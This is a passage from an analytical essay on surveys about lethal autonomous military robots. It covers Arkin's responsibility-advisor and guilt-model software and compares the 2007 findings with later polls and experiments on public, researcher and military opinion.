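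Moshkina and Arkin also argued that Sparrow had overlooked the possibility of building the laws of war into the robot. This would help if it made war crimes rarer, but someone would still have to be held responsible for any that occurred.

Their main answer was to make people accept responsibility before the mission, using software they called a "responsibility advisor". The operator logs in with a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and chooses a mission that a commander has already approved. The advisor then displays each obligation that authorizes the robot to use lethal force, in plain language. The operator must accept each one before seeing the next, and can read about relevant real cases. The advisor then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

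Arkin and colleagues tried the prototype on two scenarios, with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user. One scenario recreated a real event in which Taliban fighters had gathered in a cemetery. The advisor correctly displayed the mission's requirement to fire on enemy targets and its prohibition on firing near cultural property. This result did not show that operators would understand the rules or do more than click through the screens. Further experiments were under way to test whether the advisor made people follow the laws of war more closely.

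A signature makes it clear who has agreed to answer for the robot. Whether it is fair to hold that person responsible depends on what they could foresee. The robot's design does more than the signature to make its behavior foreseeable, because the governor's rules are explicit and people can inspect them. Arkin and colleagues did not advocate opaque machine learning for any of the ethical components, and they ruled out changes through learning during a mission. They argued that responsibility therefore returns to the people who designed, deployed and commanded the robot, because those people controlled its "beliefs".

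But a robot can follow every rule and still kill the wrong person if it mistakes a civilian for a fighter. The operator has read the rules but has no similar way to check how the robot will recognize targets. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner assumed that robots would eventually tell targets apart accurately enough, but acknowledged that the technology of the time couldn't do this in most situations. Until robots can, Sparrow's objection still applies to errors of recognition. Arkin and colleagues also wrote that it would be naive to say the advisor would solve every problem of responsibility.

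Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard later made a similar proposal. According to Chomanski's *A Moral Bind?* (2023), they would allow an autonomous weapon only if someone accepted responsibility in advance, even for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. They called this a "moral gambit". The proposal explicitly covers the case that troubles Sparrow, but it requires someone to take the blame for bad luck.

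### Emotions and the ethical adaptor

Respondents also considered whether certain emotions could be beneficial in a military robot, supposing that robots could have them.

| Emotion | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 59% | 22% |
| Guilt | 49% | 33% |
| Fear | 36% | 45% |
| Happiness | 28% | 38% |
| Anger | 11% | 75% |

Moshkina and Arkin inferred that people may be open to emotions that would make robots more humane and more responsible for their actions. The ranking fits this inference, although the researchers did not ask respondents for their reasons. Arkin distrusted emotion in battle. Respondents seem to have agreed about anger, but most thought sympathy could be useful, with support ranging from 50% in the military group to 65% among the public.

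The project built a model of guilt, the "ethical adaptor". Arkin and colleagues stressed that the robot would not feel anything. "Guilt" is a number that rises when an attack does more unintended harm than the robot had estimated, or when operators criticize the robot's conduct. As the number passes successive thresholds, the software switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, the robot can no longer fire and is limited to work such as reconnaissance. The number cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

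In one simulated mission, a robotic aircraft dropped a guided bomb, expecting no harm to civilians. The bomb killed two noncombatants and badly damaged a building. With the maximum set at 100, the adaptor calculated the guilt as

0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The 2 is the number of noncombatants killed. The 50 is the penalty for underestimating noncombatant deaths by one level, and the 25 is the penalty for underestimating damage to buildings by one level. The 0.75 is a multiplier that reflects the mission's importance. A more important mission would have a lower multiplier and so produce less guilt.

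The two deaths added only 1.5 points, while the failure to predict them added 37.5. With these settings, the adaptor mostly penalizes miscalculation, so an attack that killed two civilians as expected would barely affect it. Arkin and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily as a demonstration, and different numbers could give deaths much more weight. They also gave the death of a friendly soldier infinite weight, which would disable every weapon at once.

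Respondents preferred sympathy to guilt, but Arkin and colleagues chose guilt because they could adapt an existing mathematical model of it from psychology and found few models of compassion. They also argued that the laws of war already require a good deal of compassion, so a robot that obeyed them would behave compassionately. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to add sympathy and compassion to robots outside the military, such as those that care for children or the elderly. That paper does not cite the survey.

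### What Arkin told the Army

The survey had little visible influence on the software. The paper on the responsibility advisor cites it only for the definitions of the two kinds of robot. The software's design probably influenced the survey's questions about emotions, rather than the reverse, since Moshkina and Arkin cited Arkin's 2007 design to justify asking them. In the project's final report, Arkin listed six stages of work on the software, beginning with its philosophical and legal foundations, and did not mention the survey in any of them.

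Arkin nevertheless told the Army that the results "characterize the decision-making space for the deployment of intelligent robotic weaponry". The final report repeats most of the survey's conclusions almost word for word, including the doubtful one about ethics and human control. It describes the typical respondent but omits the technical report's warning about the limits of the sample.

The survey's answers on rules and responsibility are of limited use in deciding about deployment. If a representative survey found the same, the Army would have reason to think the public might blame commanders and designers for an autonomous robot's errors. The answers don't establish who would be legally liable, or whether a particular robot follows the laws of war.

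## Do later surveys agree?

Later surveys agree with the 2007 survey's main finding that people are less willing to accept a robot's use of force when no human controls it. One poll contradicts the finding that military respondents were more accepting than the public, but it probably included few serving members of the military. Many of Moshkina and Arkin's questions about ethics have no counterpart in later surveys. None of the later researchers reused the 2007 questionnaire, so every comparison is between different people's answers to different questions.

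### Acceptance and autonomy

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the closest recent test. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Between 28 January and 2 March 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 internet users, 1,000 in each of nine countries, with quotas for gender, age and region. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses involved lethal force and three did not, and within each set the machine's share of the decision increased from one use to the next.

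| Use of AI | Lethal | US | UK | Germany | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | No | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.40 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | No | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | 4.99 | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.36 |
| Identifying targets for future air strikes | Yes | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.38 |
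| Suggesting attack options during combat | Yes | 4.83 | 4.45 | 4.80 | 5.28 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | Yes | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.15 | 5.06 |

Fully autonomous lethal force received the lowest rating in all nine countries. In Germany, it averaged 0.65 points below AI that only suggests attacks, compared with 0.52 in the United States and 0.22 in Taiwan. In most countries, respondents gave similar ratings to the two uses that left the lethal decision to a human. This resembles the 2007 pattern, in which acceptance fell more when the robot gained authority over lethal force than when a robot first replaced the soldier.

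The drop was smaller than in 2007. It was 0.52 points, about 9% of the range of a seven-point scale. In the 2007 Situations set, the roboticists' average differed by 0.8 points between the robot as an extension and the autonomous robot, which is 20% of the range of a five-point scale. The smaller drop doesn't show that people have grown used to the idea of autonomous weapons, because Moshkina and Arkin kept the task the same and changed only who controlled it, while Jungherr and colleagues described a different task each time. Their autonomous weapon was also a "defense system", which may sound more acceptable than a robot sent to attack.

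The average for this weapon was below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) These averages exclude people who felt unable to judge, who were 22% of the American sample on this item.

In the same survey, Americans gave an average agreement of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Taken literally, that rules out the weapon they rated 4.31. People may hold the principle but make an exception for defense, or they may tend to agree with statements researchers give them. Either way, a survey with only one of these questions would have been misleading.

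Jungherr and colleagues also examined who supports military AI. The best predictor was a belief that AI benefits society. Each additional point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six uses. Hawkish views on military force came next, at 0.17 points. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to support for the six uses together, but it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous weapon. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they want their own army to have such a powerful technology if others do.

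Given these results, the 2007 respondents were probably more accepting of lethal robots than a typical population, since 95% of them had a positive view of technology. The effect of hawkishness also fits the 2007 finding that the groups most willing to accept killing by soldiers were the most willing to accept killing by robots.

Later surveys of the general public do not show the 2007 gap between Americans and others. Americans rated the autonomous weapon higher than Germans, Finns and Britons did, but lower than people in France, Italy, Spain and Taiwan. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI. However, Moshkina and Arkin found their gap among roboticists, and none of these later studies compared American roboticists with foreign ones.

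An earlier poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, a Canadian think tank, asked people to compare remotely operated weapons with autonomous ones. *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) reports 1,002 responses to an online questionnaire in 14 languages. If their country went to war, 71% would not support using autonomous weapons over remotely operated ones, and 60% would rather be attacked by remotely operated weapons. Anyone could take part, so this sample is no more representative than the one from 2007, but the poll does show a preference for human control in a different group of volunteers.

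People also seem to reason differently about remotely controlled and autonomous weapons. Millar and Moon described a 2012 study by Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos that asked about arming Predator drones. Participants who supported remotely controlled Predators gave practical reasons, such as soldiers' safety. When the same people rejected autonomous Predators, they mostly cited the principle that humans should always make life-and-death decisions.

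### Changes in wording and changes in opinion

In May 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter had the polling company YouGov ask 1,000 Americans how they felt about the trend toward completely autonomous weapons in war. This is the poll that the openDemocracy article described. According to the University of Massachusetts Amherst's *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), 55% were opposed, including 39% strongly opposed, and nearly 20% were unsure.

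Other pollsters asked different questions. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, asked Americans in 2015 whether they approved of their country developing autonomous weapons. Ipsos polled people in many countries for Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, put opposition in these polls at about 61%. The December 2020 round found 62% opposed across 28 countries.

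In 2025, Gallup asked Americans about developing autonomous weapons, first without conditions and then supposing that other countries developed them first. Vigers and Lall reported the results in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. In February 2026, the firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) gives separate figures for researching such weapons and deploying them.

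| Poll | Question about autonomous weapons | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter's poll, US, 2013 | Feelings about the trend toward using them | about 25% | 55% |
| Horowitz, US, 2015 | US development | 38% | 48% |
| Ipsos, 28 countries, 2020 | Use in war | – | 62% |
| Gallup, US, 2025 | US development | 39% | 48% |
| Gallup, US, 2025 | US development if other nations go first | 53% | 32% |
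| ITIF, US, 2026 | Development and deployment | 21% | 62% |

The 62% in the last row combines the 49% who wanted research without deployment and the 13% who opposed any research.

The surveys in the table differ too much in their questions and answer options to show a trend. Support in the United States was 39% in Gallup's poll and 21% in ITIF's a few months later, but ITIF offered a middle option of research without deployment, which nearly half the respondents chose. In Gallup's poll, support rose by 14 points when the question mentioned other countries. Axios' headline, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), named China, but the question was about other countries in general.

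Horowitz's question and Gallup's first question are the most similar in the table. Both are about American development, and they gave almost the same results ten years apart. This is only weak evidence that opinion was stable, because Horowitz used a convenience sample. In the 2007 survey's public group, 25% accepted an autonomous robot taking human life and 43% accepted such a robot in the six jobs. Both figures are within the range of the later polls, but almost any figure that different wording might have produced would be too.

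Questions about human control get more one-sided answers. In ITIF's poll, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. In a survey for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 75% of Americans wanted meaningful human judgment in such decisions, Rocco reported in *New Poll*. In the full results (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), 66% definitely or probably wanted safeguards to prevent the military from using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for weapons without human oversight. That question combines two issues, so a respondent worried only about surveillance might have said yes.

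Gallup found that men were more likely than women to support AI-enabled weapons, which suggests that the 2007 sample, which was 89% male, overstated acceptance. But older Americans were also more supportive than younger ones, and most of the 2007 respondents were under 40, so the two biases may partly cancel out.

### The dispute over context

Horowitz argued that opposition to autonomous weapons depends on the context. Some respondents in the 2015 survey answered the plain question about development. Others were told that the weapons would protect American troops on ships and bases more effectively than the alternatives. Opposition was lower in the second group. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the "public conscience" mentioned in the Martens Clause.

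Horowitz objected to asking about these weapons "in a vacuum", as Carpenter had done, for two reasons. People who dislike all weapons will say they oppose autonomous ones, so their answers don't show what they think of autonomy itself. People who know little about the subject may picture the robots in *The Terminator*.

Carpenter replied in a 2016 post on the blog Duck of Minerva that leading questions can produce almost any answer. Horowitz had supplied only favorable contexts in his experiment. He never asked respondents to imagine that the weapons malfunctioned or killed civilians, though people in Carpenter's poll had raised such worries without prompting. Carpenter thought it better to ask a neutral question and let respondents explain their answers in their own words, which implies that conscience is what people believe before someone gives them a practical reason to set it aside.

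Millar and Moon largely sided with Carpenter. They agreed that Horowitz's contexts were one-sided and added that someone could approve of protecting troops without thinking about the technology. But they defended including the statement that autonomous weapons would be more effective than every alternative, because it distinguishes these weapons from others and could matter morally.

Carpenter's neutral question measured what people thought at the time, while Horowitz's experiment measured how they might respond if they came to believe a particular claim. Horowitz's result helps predict how opinion would change if the weapons proved effective, but it cannot show that the public already accepts them.

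Carpenter's objection applies to the 2007 survey, since Moshkina and Arkin asked people to assume that robots would follow the rules and never asked them to assume the opposite. Horowitz's first objection applies less, because they also asked about human soldiers and so could separate opposition to killing in war from opposition to machines that decide to kill. Carpenter, Gallup and ITIF did not make this comparison. However, it may have influenced the answers about robots, as Millar and Moon warned.

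### Error, responsibility and dignity

In June 2022, Rosendorf and colleagues tested how far three common objections explain opposition to autonomous weapons. They gave 999 American adults a scenario about a UN-backed operation against the armed group Boko Haram. A commander had to choose between two drones to attack a suspected training camp in a Nigerian village. A human pilot would pick the target for one, and a computer program would pick it for the other. The researchers gave different groups different information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

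When respondents were given no risk figures, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. When the two drones were equally risky, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled, which implies that about 13% chose it. When the remotely controlled drone was modestly riskier, the odds rose another tenfold, which implies that about 61% chose the autonomous one. A larger safety advantage for the autonomous drone made no significant further difference.

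Beliefs about error therefore matter a lot. In a separate sample of 300 Americans, people estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the human-piloted one. But these beliefs can't explain all the opposition, because people who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the human pilot, as did more than a third when the autonomous drone was safer.

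The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a later experiment by Rosendorf and others in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

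The 2007 survey resembles the version of the drone experiment with equal risks, since respondents had to suppose that robots and soldiers followed the same rules. In both studies, people still preferred human control. Moshkina and Arkin never asked people to suppose that robots would make fewer mistakes than soldiers, which Arkin expected of future robots. The drone experiment suggests that acceptance would have been much higher if they had, but it provides no evidence that such robots are possible.

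Respondents who were told that officers would be held accountable for unlawful killings were no more likely than others to choose the autonomous drone. In another sample of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% thought the same about moral responsibility. These beliefs did not predict which drone people preferred.

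This is compatible with the 2007 result that most respondents blamed military authorities and designers for an autonomous robot's errors. A person can think commanders deserve blame and still doubt that a court would convict them. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, 53% of those who opposed autonomous weapons said the weapons would be unaccountable, and 66% said letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line.

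None of these studies repeated the full 2007 comparison of soldiers, commanders, politicians, designers and robots. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) studied part of it in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, which reports three experiments with a representative American sample. They varied the degree of autonomy and measured how much people blamed a drone's operators for civilian deaths. Moshkina and Arkin had left the operator off their list for autonomous robots.

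Research outside warfare gives some support to the finding that 41% held the robot itself responsible. Millar and Moon described an experiment by Kahn and colleagues (2012) in which a talkative robot wrongly denied people a $20 prize. Participants held the robot less responsible than they would a human but more responsible than they would a vending machine.

The evidence on dignity is mixed. When Rosendorf and colleagues questioned 836 of the original participants again a month later, those more concerned about human dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But in the sample of 1,037, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by one drone and by the other, though 41% thought killing by a computer program was less ethical. Moshkina and Arkin did not ask about dignity.

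### Researchers and the military

In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of the 3,030 researchers they e-mailed, 524 (17%) responded. Of the respondents asked, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. If their own employer decided to work on such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to.

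These researchers sound more hostile than the 2007 roboticists, 31% of whom accepted an autonomous robot taking human life. The difference may not reflect a change of opinion, since someone can accept an army's lawful use of a weapon without wanting colleagues to build it. The two professions may also differ. Of the 2007 roboticists, 27% had military experience. Machine learning researchers working in the United States gave its military an average trust rating of 0.73 out of 3, against 1.56 among the American public. Zhang and colleagues had a proper list of people to contact, which Moshkina and Arkin lacked, but their response rate was low, so self-selection may still have affected the results. Roboticists do not appear as a separate group in any of these later surveys.

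The surveys conflict more directly on the views of military respondents. In 2007, military respondents were more accepting of autonomous robots than the public was, by 12 points in the Roles set and 19 in the Situations set. In Carpenter's 2013 poll, 73% of active-duty personnel and 63% of veterans opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 55% of the whole sample. Active-duty personnel are less than 1% of American adults, so a sample of 1,000 cannot contain many. The veterans' figure is more reliable, but it is only eight points above that for the whole sample.

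The two military groups also differed. Half of the 2007 group were also roboticists, and many had answered notices about robots. Galliott and Wyatt (2020), who studied Australian officer cadets, noted that researchers generally assumed military personnel would support autonomous weapons more than civilians do. Neither the 2007 survey nor Carpenter's poll is strong enough to show whether that assumption is correct.

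Research on serving officers has concentrated on trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Lushenko varied several features of an AI system used in high-level decisions. Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when humans kept some control, and when there was international oversight. In an earlier summary, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) wrote that the officers generally questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in a war against a near-equal power.

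The preference for human control and non-lethal uses fits the 2007 results. But Lushenko defined trust as willingness to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. An officer might trust a weapon in this sense and still think using it is wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether officers are more accepting of such weapons than civilians are.

There is even less evidence on policymakers, the most accepting group in 2007. Rosendorf and colleagues mention a survey of American local officials that pointed to some aversion to autonomous weapons, but that result does not show whether officials are more or less averse than the public.

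### Other findings from 2007

Later respondents also cited the main benefit and concern that people saw in lethal robots in 2007: saving soldiers' lives and risking civilian lives. Carpenter let people give their own reasons and described them in a 2014 article for *The Washington Post*'s Monkey Cage blog. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops or national security. Opponents often mentioned civilians, along with humanity and moral conscience. Because these people were not choosing from a list, the 2007 answers probably did not come just from the options that Moshkina and Arkin offered. Hardly any of Carpenter's respondents thought that robots might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers, which was the argument behind Arkin's project.

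Later surveys partly support the finding that acceptance depends on the job. People in all nine countries studied by Jungherr and colleagues preferred non-lethal uses of AI, much as the 2007 respondents preferred robots for reconnaissance. But none of the later researchers asked about crowd control, guarding prisoners or hostage rescue, so the 2007 answers are the only evidence of low acceptance of autonomous robots in those jobs.

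In 2007, 69% of respondents believed that robots would make wars easier to start. Some of Carpenter's respondents worried about this too, but nobody measured how common the worry was. Later researchers also did not retest the effects of firearms experience and spirituality, the demand for higher ethical standards, or the views on which emotions would be useful.

The later surveys also did not repeat the question of whether a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order, which 59% of respondents supported in 2007. YouGov (2026) found in July that 73% of Americans did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11% did. That question was about AI in general, and a person could distrust a robot's judgment and still want it to be able to refuse an order to kill.
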